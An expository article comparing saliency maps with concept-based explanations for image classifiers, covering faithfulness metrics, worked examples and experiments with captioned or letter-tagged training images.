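# Comparing concept-based explanations with saliency maps: faithfulness and the search for a common metric

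## What saliency maps and concept explanations tell you

Saliency maps and concept-based explanations are two ways to explain the output of an image classifier, a program that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list. A saliency map (also called a heatmap or pixel attribution) is an array of numbers, one for how much each pixel or region counted towards a prediction. A concept-based explanation is a list of features that a person can recognise, such as stripes or a yellow beak, with a number for how much each one counted. If a classifier labels a photograph "zebra", the saliency map is a picture with some parts brighter than others, and the concept-based explanation is something like "stripes 6, grass 2".

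People use saliency maps and concept explanations to find out why a classifier made a mistake, or whether it gets right answers for bad reasons. Both uses require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the classifier computes. Comparing the faithfulness of the two kinds is hard because saliency maps are expressed in pixels and concept explanations in concepts, a difference that comes from how researchers make them.

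### Layers, activations and logits

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. In a convolutional layer, the activations form a coarse grid over the picture, with one number per channel in each cell. A channel responds to some kind of pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. Channels in early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, while those in late layers respond mostly to things more like object parts.

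In a common design, the final layers average each channel over the whole grid, multiply each average by a weight learned for a given class, and add up the products. The sum is the logit, the raw score for that class. A last step converts the logits of all classes into probabilities. ResNet-50, which many experiments on explanations use, has this design. Its usual version chooses among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

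### Saliency maps

The earliest saliency maps used the gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes as each pixel's value changes. Once the score has levelled off, the gradient is zero even at a pixel that helped raise it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit.

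Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares the picture x with a baseline x′, usually a black image, for which the network's score is close to zero. The method fades from the baseline to the picture, averages the gradient over the whole fade, and multiplies by how much the pixel changed:

```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα      (α from 0 to 1)
```

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2. Since x changes by 2, it gets a credit of 1, which is the whole rise. In general, the credits of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

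Grad-CAM works from activations instead of pixels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) average the gradient of the class score over each channel's grid in the last convolutional layer to get that channel's weight. They multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels up cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero, since those cells probably belong to another class. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for VGG) and is stretched to fit the image. When they applied Grad-CAM to a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, the maps highlighted people's heads. The training images came from image search results in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

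*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) needs no access to the network's internals. It covers random parts of the picture many times and records the class probability each time. A pixel's importance is the average probability over the versions in which that pixel stayed visible. The masks start as small grids of on-off cells, which the method enlarges with soft edges, because switching single pixels on and off can make the network's output vary widely. In one example, ResNet-50 found a cow in a picture of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

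That last step is a guess, though a sensible one. The map marks a sheep, and the researchers inferred the role of its colour. The doctors and nurses are a similar case. Selvaraju and colleagues write that the network used "face / hairstyle", but a bright patch over a head doesn't show which of the two it used. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe this as the general limit of such maps, which show the "where" of a decision but not the "what".

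### Concept-based explanations

With TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, the user picks the "what" in advance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect example pictures of a concept, say stripes, and a second set of random pictures. In some of their experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. They run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and train a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector. For a picture x and a class k, they then compute how the logit responds to a small push of the activations in that direction:

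```
S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v
```

Here f(x) stands for the activations at the chosen layer, h_k for the rest of the network up to the logit of class k, and v for the concept vector, scaled to length one. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which the response is positive:

```
TCAV score = (number of class-k pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of class-k pictures)
```

A score of 0.9 for stripes and "zebra" means that for 90% of zebra pictures, a push towards stripes raises the zebra logit. It does not mean that stripes supply 90% of the logit. The score depends only on the sign of the change in the logit, so a concept that raises the logit on every picture scores 1, whether it raises it a little or a lot.

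Any set of pictures produces a vector, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This removes meaningless vectors, but the result still depends considerably on the choice of example pictures. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) built vectors for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, using two different labelled photo collections. Both collections were good enough to learn the concepts from, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity for "rock" was slightly negative, so "rock" in such an explanation means whatever separated the pictures with rocks from those without in the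 particular collection used.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thought of. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed that limit with ACE. The method goes through these steps:

- Cut about 50 pictures of one class into segments, at three sizes, to catch textures, parts and whole objects.
- Run every segment through the network and cluster the segments whose activations lie close together.
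- Throw out the segments that fit their cluster badly.
- Treat each remaining cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score.

For basketball pictures, the top concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. A user of TCAV might never have tested for jerseys. Both methods are still in use, and *FastCAV* (2025) offers a faster way to compute the vectors for either.

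Clustering forces every segment into exactly one concept. Matrix factorisation allows mixtures. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, whose method goes by the name ICE, arrange the activations in a table V with one row per grid cell of each picture and one column per channel. They then look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

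```
V = S P + U,   with no negative numbers in S or P
```

The rows of P are the concept vectors, S gives the amount of each concept in each cell, and U is what remains unexplained. Because nothing in S or P is negative, concepts can add up but never cancel. If the network ends in averaging and a weighted sum, as ResNet-50 does, the logit is the sum of each concept's average amount times a fixed weight, plus a contribution from U and a constant. When Zhang and colleagues left out U and ran ResNet-50 on SP alone, with 30 or more concepts per class, accuracy fell by 2 to 5%.

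CRAFT factorises in the same way, but on crops of pictures and after averaging over the grid, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as one concept. It measures importance by varying the amounts of all concepts at random and calculating how much of the variation in the output each one accounts for, including its interactions with the others. CRAFT also draws a separate heatmap for each concept. Fel and colleagues lead with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants", the latter common in pictures of people clearing snow. The factorisation yields only a direction and the crops that score highest on it, so a person has to look at the crops and name the concept.

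Sparse autoencoders, a more recent tool for the same job, are small networks that re-express each activation as a combination of a few directions from a larger set. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed that ACE, ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders all solve the same problem of rebuilding a table of activations from a limited set of concept vectors, but under different constraints. ACE allows one concept per row, ICE and CRAFT allow no negative numbers, and sparse autoencoders allow only a few non-zero numbers.

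Concept bottleneck models, by contrast, build the concepts into the classifier. Koh and colleagues introduced them in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, such as wing colour for a bird or bone spurs in an X-ray, and then computes the label from those predictions alone. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) writes this as f(x) = q(h(x)), where h predicts the concepts from the input and q predicts the label from the concepts. A user can correct a wrong concept and see whether the label changes.

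Such a model predicts the label only from the concepts, which should make it faithful by construction. However, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the predicted concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there, so "wing colour" may be a misleading name for what the model computes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark with synthetic images, also names three later variants (CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM) whose label predictors receive image information beyond the listed concepts, so the concept list does not fully explain their predictions. A bottleneck model also replaces an ordinary classifier, so it is of little help in explaining a network that already exists. For this reason, Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, separate bottleneck models from methods that explain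 existing networks.

### One prediction or a whole class

Saliency maps are local, meaning each one explains a single prediction. TCAV and ACE are global and explain how the network treats a class. To learn from saliency maps whether ears matter for "cat", someone has to look through the maps of many cats and form an impression. A TCAV score for ears summarizes their influence across the whole class in one number, but it doesn't show whether they mattered for a particular image.

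ICE and CRAFT estimate how important each concept is for a class and how much of each concept is present in a given picture. A bottleneck model is similar, since it applies a fixed rule from concepts to labels but predicts the concepts separately for each picture. The most important concept for a class can differ from the most important one for a particular picture. Fel and colleagues (2023) found the top concept for each picture in a network's "lemon" class. It was the texture of the peel in 90% of them. In a smaller group it was a pile of round yellow objects, and the network was right on only 40% of those pictures. The class-wide ranking would give the wrong explanation for one of those mistakes.

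### Faithfulness and plausibility

Selvaraju and colleagues define the faithfulness of a visualisation as its ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person. The two are easy to confuse because a common test of saliency maps was whether they fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a network may recognise cows by the grass or cars by the road. A map that marks the road is then correct, but it fails the box test.

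The opposite error also happens. Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and others in which networks with randomised weights gave saliency maps similar to those of the trained network. Such a map may look convincing but carry little information about what the network learned in training. Concept explanations can mislead in the same way. A network's activations for photographs of St Bernards may encode grass, and a factorisation may find it, even if the St Bernard logit does not depend on grass.

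The Grad-CAM paper tests both faithfulness and plausibility. To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of a picture one at a time, recorded how the score changed, and compared the result with the saliency map. Over 2,510 pictures, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for an older gradient method. To measure plausibility, they took a network that answers questions about pictures and compared its Grad-CAM maps with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. That correlation was 0.136. The faithfulness and plausibility figures should not be compared, because the networks and tasks differ. A method could also do well on one test and fail the other.

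Kumar and Ahuja write down a general form for faithfulness that does not mention pixels or concepts:

```
Faith(E; d, s) = ∫ d( φ(X), s(E(X)) ) dX
```

φ(X) is the model's output for the picture X, and E(X) is the explanation. The surrogate s is a rule that computes a predicted output from the explanation alone, and d is a distance, for example the absolute difference between two logits. In practice one replaces the integral with an average over a test set. Despite its name the quantity is an error, so lower is better, and zero means that the explanation is enough to reproduce the model's output on every picture.

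The formula seems to provide the common scale that a comparison needs, but it requires a choice of s. For concepts, a natural choice is the linear surrogate, which multiplies each concept's amount by its importance and adds up the results. Many saliency methods have no such rule. Grad-CAM, for instance, discards the negative cells, and nobody has specified how to convert the remaining brightness back to a logit. Researchers have mostly tested maps with deletion and insertion scores instead, which track the class probability as pixels are removed or restored in order of claimed importance.

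### A worked example

Suppose a picture has four patches and a network has two channels in its last layer, one for stripes and one for grass. The zebra logit is 3 times the average stripes activation plus 1 times the average grass activation.

| Patch | Stripes | Grass | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both averages are 2, so the logit is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Each patch contributes (3 × stripes + grass) / 4, where the division by four comes from the averaging. The contributions 3, 4, 1 and 0 form a saliency map, the same one that Grad-CAM's formula gives here. By concept, stripes contribute 6 and grass contributes 2, which is how ICE would split the logit. Both explanations add up to 8, so with addition as the surrogate, both have zero error. The same is true for any other picture given to this network.

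A saliency map and a concept explanation sum the same patch-by-concept table in different orders. The map adds up the concepts within each patch, while the concept explanation adds up the patches for each concept, and neither set of totals determines the other. Suppose the first patch changes from (4, 0) to (0, 12), so that it holds a lot of grass and no stripes. The map is still 3, 4, 1, 0, but the concept contributions are now 3 for stripes and 5 for grass, so grass has become the main reason for the label "zebra". If instead all of the original picture's activations are moved into the first patch, making it (8, 8) and the rest zero, the concept contributions stay at 6 and 2, while the map becomes 8, 0, 0, 0.

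TCAV gives a third result. If the two concept vectors lie along the two channels, a push towards either stripes or grass raises the zebra logit on every picture. Both concepts therefore score 1, although stripes have three times the weight of grass.

An incorrect map can also have an error of zero. A map that assigned all 8 points to the fourth patch, which is empty, would still add up to the logit. Removing patches reveals the mistake, because blanking out the fourth patch leaves the logit at 8, whereas blanking out the first lowers it to 5, a drop of exactly the 3 points that the correct map assigns to it. The same check works for concepts, since removing stripes everywhere lowers the logit to 2. The largest drop is 4 from removing a patch and 6 from removing a concept, but this does not make the concept explanation more faithful, because both explanations were already exact.

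## Why compare them, and what makes a comparison unfair

Papers on concept explanations usually begin with what saliency maps fail to do. Kim and colleagues object that users have no control over which concepts a map picks up. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that heatmaps for bird classifiers usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps for different birds look almost the same. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) hypothesizes that saliency maps did not help people with ImageNet pictures because the maps show where the important features are but not what they are. The evidence is correlational. The maps were less useful when the features they highlighted for two classes were more alike.

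### The case for a shared benchmark

All of these papers claim that concepts tell people something that maps don't, and testing that claim requires an experiment with both. Many evaluations include only concept methods. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes a score for how consistent a method's concepts are. The score can be used to compare concept methods with each other, but not with Grad-CAM, which has no concepts to score.

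Anyone explaining a classifier has to choose a method, and some methods take more work than others. Grad-CAM needs one picture and one gradient computation. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept method that needs a language model to suggest concepts, a segmentation model to find them in pictures, and, for each concept, 100 segments that contain it and 100 that don't. Elisha and colleagues warn that the language model's biases may carry over into the explanations. If an engineer learns no more from the result than from a heatmap, the extra work has only added sources of error.

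Ramaswamy and colleagues cite research in which people preferred concept explanations to heatmaps because they resembled human reasoning, but that preference is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), an audit of concept explanations, tested faithfulness by masking the image regions relevant to a concept and checking whether the concept's response changed. How closely the response was linked to those regions depended strongly on the concept.

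There is no formal barrier to a comparison. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) treats concept explanations as a generalisation of scores for input features. A method called DictXAI makes the connection concrete. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, write a picture x as a weighted sum of entries from a fixed dictionary, plus a remainder. One of their formulas for the credit of entry j is

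```
R_j = f(x) − f(x − α_j d_j)
```

where f is the model's output, d_j the entry and α_j its amount in the picture. If the entries are pen strokes or textures, the result is a concept explanation. If each entry is a single pixel, and the weights reproduce the picture exactly, the formula blacks out one pixel at a time and gives a saliency map.

### The case against

A saliency map shows where the evidence is, and a concept explanation shows what it is. In the zebra example, both were exact, so asking which was better is like asking whether a shop's sales by month are more accurate than its sales by product. A benchmark that checks only one kind of breakdown will favour the method that produces it.

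Even two saliency maps may answer different questions. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort maps by whether the question names an alternative and by how broad the categories are:

| | Single class | Group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative | Why sports car? | Why car? |
| With an alternative | Why sports car and not convertible? | Why car and not truck? |

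Mixed questions are possible too, such as "why sports car and not other cars?". A saliency method can answer a question with an alternative if it is applied to the difference between two class scores instead of to one score. A group's score is the sum of the scores of its classes. The answers to different questions can differ considerably. For example, fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to separating a dog from a cat.

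The usual deletion score follows the probability of one class, so it doesn't measure whether a map separates that class from a rival. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues therefore propose four new scores. One of them removes the pixels that a map marks as evidence for class B over class A, in steps from 10% to 90% of the picture, and measures how far A then leads B. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a method called IIA scored 25.07 and Grad-CAM 22.64. On CDROP, an older score for the same kind of question, Grad-CAM led 8.15 to 7.85. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed. However, three of the four researchers had helped develop IIA, and the reversal shows at least that which method ranks higher can depend on the formula.

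Their taxonomy doesn't distinguish "where" from "what", and their experiments leave out concept methods. An appendix suggests extending the scheme to TCAV by asking why a concept supports one class rather than another. This would be easy to calculate. TCAV takes the dot product of a logit's gradient and a concept vector, so the concept score for the difference between two logits is just the difference between their scores, S_A(x) − S_B(x). A map and a concept explanation can thus answer the same question, such as "why husky and not shih-tzu?", where the map might mark the eyes and the concept explanation might name "blue eyes". The taxonomy gives a good reason not to compare answers to different questions, but explanations in different formats can still be compared when they answer the same one.

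Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) compare explanation formats in *FunnyBirds*, a benchmark of computer-drawn birds, by converting every explanation into importances for parts such as the beak and wings. They warn that such a comparison is "not absolutely fair", because explanation types suit different tasks and people may read the same explanation differently, so there may be no single correct conversion. They also doubt that one score is enough. They still make the comparison because they consider finding which regions are important, and how important, a basic task for explanations.

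That defence is fair for saliency maps but weaker for a concept method whose main advantage is supposed to be that it can tell colour from texture. How well such a method finds the beak doesn't show whether it has that advantage.

### If the task sets the question

Both arguments change once someone states what the explanation is for. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe a use as a decision, with a set of actions a, an unknown state of the world s, and a payoff u(a, s). The information in an explanation Z is worth the improvement it allows over deciding without it:

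```
value(Z) = E_z [ max_a E( u(a, s) | Z = z ) ] − max_a E( u(a, s) )
```

Z can be a heatmap, a set of examples or a summary of hidden activations, since only the payoff counts.

Suppose a classifier recognises a breed of dog by either the colour or the texture of its fur, with equal odds. An engineer has to find out which property it used, and scores 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 on average. The value of an explanation is how much it adds to that average. A saliency map marks the fur in both cases, so it adds 0. A concept explanation that names the right property 90% of the time adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Now suppose the picture contains two dogs, each equally likely to have led to the label, and the engineer has to find out which one did. The concept explanation is "fur" whichever dog led to the label, so it adds 0, while a map that marks the right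 dog 90% of the time adds 0.4.

A comparison can therefore measure the difference between "where" and "what", so that difference is not a reason to avoid comparing. The objection does hold against a single overall ranking, because the order depends on the mix of tasks. If 70% of the engineer's tasks are about colour and texture, the concept explanation averages 0.28 and the map 0.12. If 70% are about which dog, the two averages swap.

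Guo and colleagues tested their approach on medical decisions using patient records and chest X-rays. They compared LIME and SHAP, which score the importance of input features, with explanations that show a similar case. The similar cases carried more information about whether the patient had the disease. None of the explanations was concept-based, but the study shows that this approach can compare very different formats.

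However, it does not measure faithfulness, because the unknown state was the patient's disease, and an explanation might help with a diagnosis while misdescribing the classifier. A test of faithfulness needs the unknown state to be a fact about the classifier that the experimenter already knows, such as whether it uses fur colour. Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who already has both. Any benefit comes from helping real people use information they would otherwise miss, so the formula's ranking may not match the one in practice.

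### Six mismatches

Even with an agreed question, a common metric has to deal with six differences between the formats.

The most obvious source of unfairness is that saliency maps score pixels while concept-based explanations score concepts. A typical input for ResNet-50 has 224 × 224 pixels, so a full-size map holds 50,176 numbers, while a concept explanation may hold ten. If a test removes the top tenth of each, it removes about 5,000 pixels for the map and one concept for the concept explanation. If that concept is "sky", removing it may erase half the picture. The class probability may then fall further simply because the test removed more of the image.

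A difference in scope can also make a comparison unfair. Peel texture was the top concept for most of the "lemon" pictures but not all, so a class-wide explanation that names it would lose points in a picture-by-picture test. Averaging the saliency maps into one for the class doesn't help, because the lemons are in different places and the average is a blur. The same problem arises when comparing concept methods with each other. In the ConEx experiments, Elisha and colleagues removed concepts from individual pictures in order of importance. ACE doesn't give importance scores for individual pictures, so they used its class-wide TCAV scores.

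Many saliency methods assign credit to pixels, whereas most concept methods work at a hidden layer. Suppose the zebra logit for a picture is 10. Subtracting the stripes vector from the activations lowers it to 7, but blanking out the striped pixels lowers it to 2, because the animal's outline disappears too. Both operations remove the stripes, and a metric has to use one of them. Researchers disagree about which layer is better. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) assigns credit at a hidden layer, on the grounds that the usual attribution to the input can be unreliable. Schnake and colleagues prefer the input, because hidden layers are usually not comparable between networks and their units often respond to several unrelated patterns. As a result, the concepts Schnake and colleagues use can be much simpler. For handwritten digits, they are bits of pen stroke or small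 striped patches at a given angle, size and position.

Coverage matters because a map gives every pixel a number, while a list of concepts may leave part of the prediction unexplained. Suppose the listed concepts account for 7 points of a logit of 10. The error is 0 if a metric checks only the stated amounts, but 3 if it compares their total with the logit. Schnake and colleagues keep whatever their dictionary misses as an extra entry, because leaving it out could change the prediction. Visual-TCAV is an extreme case because it draws a map for one concept at a time. Elisha and colleagues left its maps out of the deletion and insertion tests in the ConEx experiments, arguing that no one concept should explain a whole prediction, so the tests would "systematically disadvantage" it. An explanation with full coverage can still be wrong, like the earlier zebra map with all its points on an empty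 patch.

The vocabulary depends on who chose the concepts and what they chose from. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used their two photo collections to explain the class "hockey arena". One gave "grandstand, goal, ice-rink, scoreboard" and the other gave "plaything, road". A poor score for the second explanation may reflect the photo collection more than the method. The number of concepts matters too. Suppose an explanation gives "wing" 6 points and "beak" 3. If someone splits "wing" into three concepts with 2 points each, "beak" moves to the top, and a test that removes the top concept first will remove the beak instead of the wing, even though the network hasn't changed. A benchmark can avoid the problem by supplying the vocabulary, as when Elisha and colleagues ran ConEx on FunnyBirds with the five bird parts as its concepts. But the result then doesn't show how well ConEx finds concepts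 by itself.

Finally, a comparison needs a rule that converts one format into the other, or both into a third. Suppose a concept explanation gives "yellow" 6 points, and the bird has a yellow beak and yellow feet, with the feet covering twice the area. Dividing the points in proportion to area gives the beak 2 and the feet 4, while dividing them equally gives each 3. The beak's score therefore depends on the rule as well as the explanation. In some cases there is no rule. LIME, as Hesse and colleagues used it, marks each pixel as important or unimportant, and they define no way to convert such a map into importance scores for parts, so it gets 0 on two of their three dimensions. On the third, which measures whether an explanation marks the parts that the network needs and no others, it beats Grad-CAM by 0.86 to 0.74 for ResNet-50. Its average across the three is 0.29, against 0.69 for Grad-CAM.

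Converting a concept-based explanation into a heatmap can also discard the information that concepts are meant to add. ConEx combines its concept maps into one heatmap with a weighted sum, then scores that heatmap with the deletion test. If a yellow beak were labeled "red" but the same pixels were marked, the deletion score would be the same.

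## The captioned-image test: concept scores against saliency maps

If researchers already know what a network relies on, they can check whether each kind of explanation reveals it, without converting pixels into concepts or the reverse. Kim and colleagues ran such a test in the paper that introduced TCAV. They trained networks that could recognise a class from either the picture or a caption written at the bottom, then compared what TCAV scores and saliency maps revealed about the networks.

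### Four networks and their captions

The dataset had three classes: zebra, cab and cucumber. In the cleanest version, every caption named the right class, so a photograph of a cab always had "cab" written on it. In the noisier versions, Kim and colleagues replaced some captions with random words such as "rabbit". At 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of losing its correct caption. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

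A network trained only on correct captions may rely on the caption, the picture or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested all four networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they took the network to rely on the picture, and if it dropped, on the caption. Accuracy on cabs stayed high for all four networks, even the one whose training captions were always correct. Accuracy on cucumbers rose with the noise level, which suggests that the networks with more reliable captions made less use of the picture.

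Kim and colleagues made two concept vectors for TCAV, one for the picture and one for the caption. They used ordinary images of the class for the picture vector. For the caption vector, they kept the word and shuffled all the other pixels so that nothing else was recognisable. The TCAV scores followed the accuracies. The picture concept scored high for cabs at every noise level, and its score for cucumbers rose as the noise increased.

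TCAV scores and accuracies follow the same trend, but they measure different things, so their values need not be equal.

A network can be accurate without captions and still give the caption more weight than the picture when both are present. In slides for their conference talk, however, Kim and colleagues equate accuracy without captions with the importance of the picture. Suppose the picture adds 1 point to the logit of the class it shows, and the caption adds 2 points to the class it names. Without captions, the right class always leads by 1 point, so accuracy is 100% and by this measure the network relies on the picture. But if a photograph of a cab has the caption "zebra", zebra wins by 2 points to 1. TCAV would not reveal the caption's greater weight, because both concepts would score 1, like stripes and grass in the zebra example.

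### What people made of the saliency maps

Kim and colleagues then tested whether saliency maps could give people the same information. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. They used two kinds of map, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of a picture, each with random noise added.

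Each worker saw maps from only one of the two networks and did six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on a 10-point scale. Workers also rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

The workers rated the right concept as more important 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With 50 workers doing six tasks each, that is about 156 right answers out of 300, six more than guessing would give on average. In more than half of the conditions, they either rated the wrong concept significantly higher or showed no significant preference. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

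Workers averaged 52% correct, but whenever one of the two map types led them to the right answer, the other did not. This would happen if workers tended to answer "caption" for one map type and "picture" for the other, whichever network they were looking at. They would then be right by luck in some conditions with each map type, and their average would be close to 50%. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is correct, the workers were responding to the general look of each map type and learning little about the network.

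### Was the comparison fair?

The task favoured saliency maps in one respect. The caption was at the bottom of the picture and the object was elsewhere, so the question was where the evidence lay, which is what a map is supposed to show. The poor result is therefore more damaging to the maps than a failure on a question about what the evidence was, such as colour or texture, would have been.

In other respects the test favoured TCAV. Kim and colleagues supplied its two concepts, with clean examples of each, and it returned a number for each concept. The rating scales named both concepts for the workers, but they had to judge from patterns of brightness how much each one mattered. A TCAV score also summarises many pictures of a class, whereas the workers saw four. The original study had no group of people who saw TCAV scores, so it compared TCAV's output with people's reading of saliency maps.

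A program could have scored the maps instead, because the position of the caption was known, but it would still need a rule for comparing the caption with the rest of the image. Suppose the caption covers 10% of the image and receives 40% of the map's total brightness. The rest of the image has more brightness in total, but the caption is six times as bright per unit of area. The result would depend on the rule, and Kim and colleagues left that choice to each worker.

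Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe the missing group in a later book chapter, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*. They write that people given TCAV scores were "almost always" able to tell which input the network depended on, but they give no figure, sample size or procedure. Their account also differs from the original. They describe one network as depending on the text and the other on the object, although the original accuracies indicated that every network depended on the picture for cabs. They also write that 52% of users were right, while the original figure is the share of answers that were right. The chapter is therefore weak evidence that TCAV scores would have helped the workers, though people should be able to pick the larger of two labelled numbers.

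A concept score would help only someone who already suspected the caption, while a saliency map can draw attention to a caption nobody had considered. Later experiments with hidden shortcuts address the case where nobody suspects the cue.

### A repeat with letter tags

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) ran the closest later experiment in *Visual-TCAV*. They used the same three classes but replaced the captions with letters in coloured squares of random size and position. Zebras got a "Z", taxis a "T" and cucumbers a "C". They trained five networks, with squares on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pictures.

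To find out what each network relied on, the researchers gave it 200 wrongly tagged pictures per class, with a "T" on cucumbers, a "C" on zebras and a "Z" on taxis. If the network still chose the right class, the object had outweighed the tag. Because the object and the tag indicate different classes, this test would detect the network in the example above, where the caption outweighs a picture that is sufficient by itself. Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose, and it fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks labelled as taxis.

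The test worked less well for taxis, because the networks had learned to give the "Z" little weight. A taxi tagged "Z" was therefore much like an untagged one, so high accuracy shows that the network can recognise taxis but not that the object would outweigh a "T". The network trained entirely on tagged pictures labelled anything without a "T" or a "C" as a zebra, whether or not there was a "Z". For these predictions, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM highlighted the whole picture. The network chose the label because two letters were missing, and a saliency map cannot mark a missing letter. TCAV could reveal this reason only if someone thought to score the "T" concept for the zebra class and found that moving the activations towards "T" lowered the zebra logit.

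TCAV did worse in this experiment than in the original. For the network trained without tags, its scores were correctly high for the objects and not for the tags. For the other four networks, both were high, even as accuracy on wrongly tagged pictures fell. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which doesn't account for the size of an effect.

Their own method, Visual-TCAV, is meant to fix this. It computes the importance of a concept for a class as

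```
a = Σ_cells ( M × Σ_i p_i × IG_i )
```

where M is a map of where the concept occurs, scaled from 0 to 1, p_i is how strongly channel i is associated with the concept, and IG_i is the positive credit that Integrated Gradients gives to that channel in that cell. A concept with a larger effect therefore gets a larger number. For cucumbers, the importance of the object and of the "T" tag closely followed the accuracies.

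De Santis and colleagues also repeated the human study with GPT-5, a language model that accepts images, in place of the workers. They used 60 pictures of cucumbers and taxis, leaving out zebras because the ground truth for that class was unclear. They tested two networks, one trained with no tags and the other with all tags. For each picture and network, GPT-5 had to choose whether the object or the tag was more responsible for the decision, or answer that it couldn't tell. They counted "couldn't tell" as wrong.

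| Explanation | Right, cucumber | Right, taxi | Right, overall | Couldn't tell, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 96.7% | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.0% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 80.0% | 65.8% | 0% |

GPT-5 did not have the same task in each row, so the gap is weaker support for concepts than it looks. For Visual-TCAV, it received two explanations, one for the object and one for the tag, each with a heatmap, example images and a number for the concept's importance, so it could answer by picking the larger number. For the other two methods, it received a single heatmap. The 98% shows that Visual-TCAV gave the larger number to the right concept in nearly every case, but perhaps little about how well heatmaps and concepts communicate in general.

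Both saliency methods did better than chance overall, and Grad-CAM was right in 84% of the cases where GPT-5 gave an answer. For the network trained entirely on tagged pictures, De Santis and colleagues found that both methods highlighted the "T" for taxis and the "C" for cucumbers. Their examples of misleading maps come from the network trained without tags. These maps do contain information about what the network relied on, so the 52% in the original study doesn't prove that saliency maps in general have none. That figure may reflect the captions, the particular maps or the difficulty of reading them. The two studies also don't show that people would do better with Grad-CAM, because GPT-5 is not a substitute for 50 people.

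### When TCAV credits an unused concept

TCAV can even give a high score to a concept that the network doesn't use at all. *Best of both worlds* (2021) shows this with pictures of bars that are either vertical or horizontal and either red or green. The label depended only on orientation, and colour was independent of it. A small network reached 99.97% accuracy in training and 100% in testing. TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers, though colour's effects were smaller than those of orientation.

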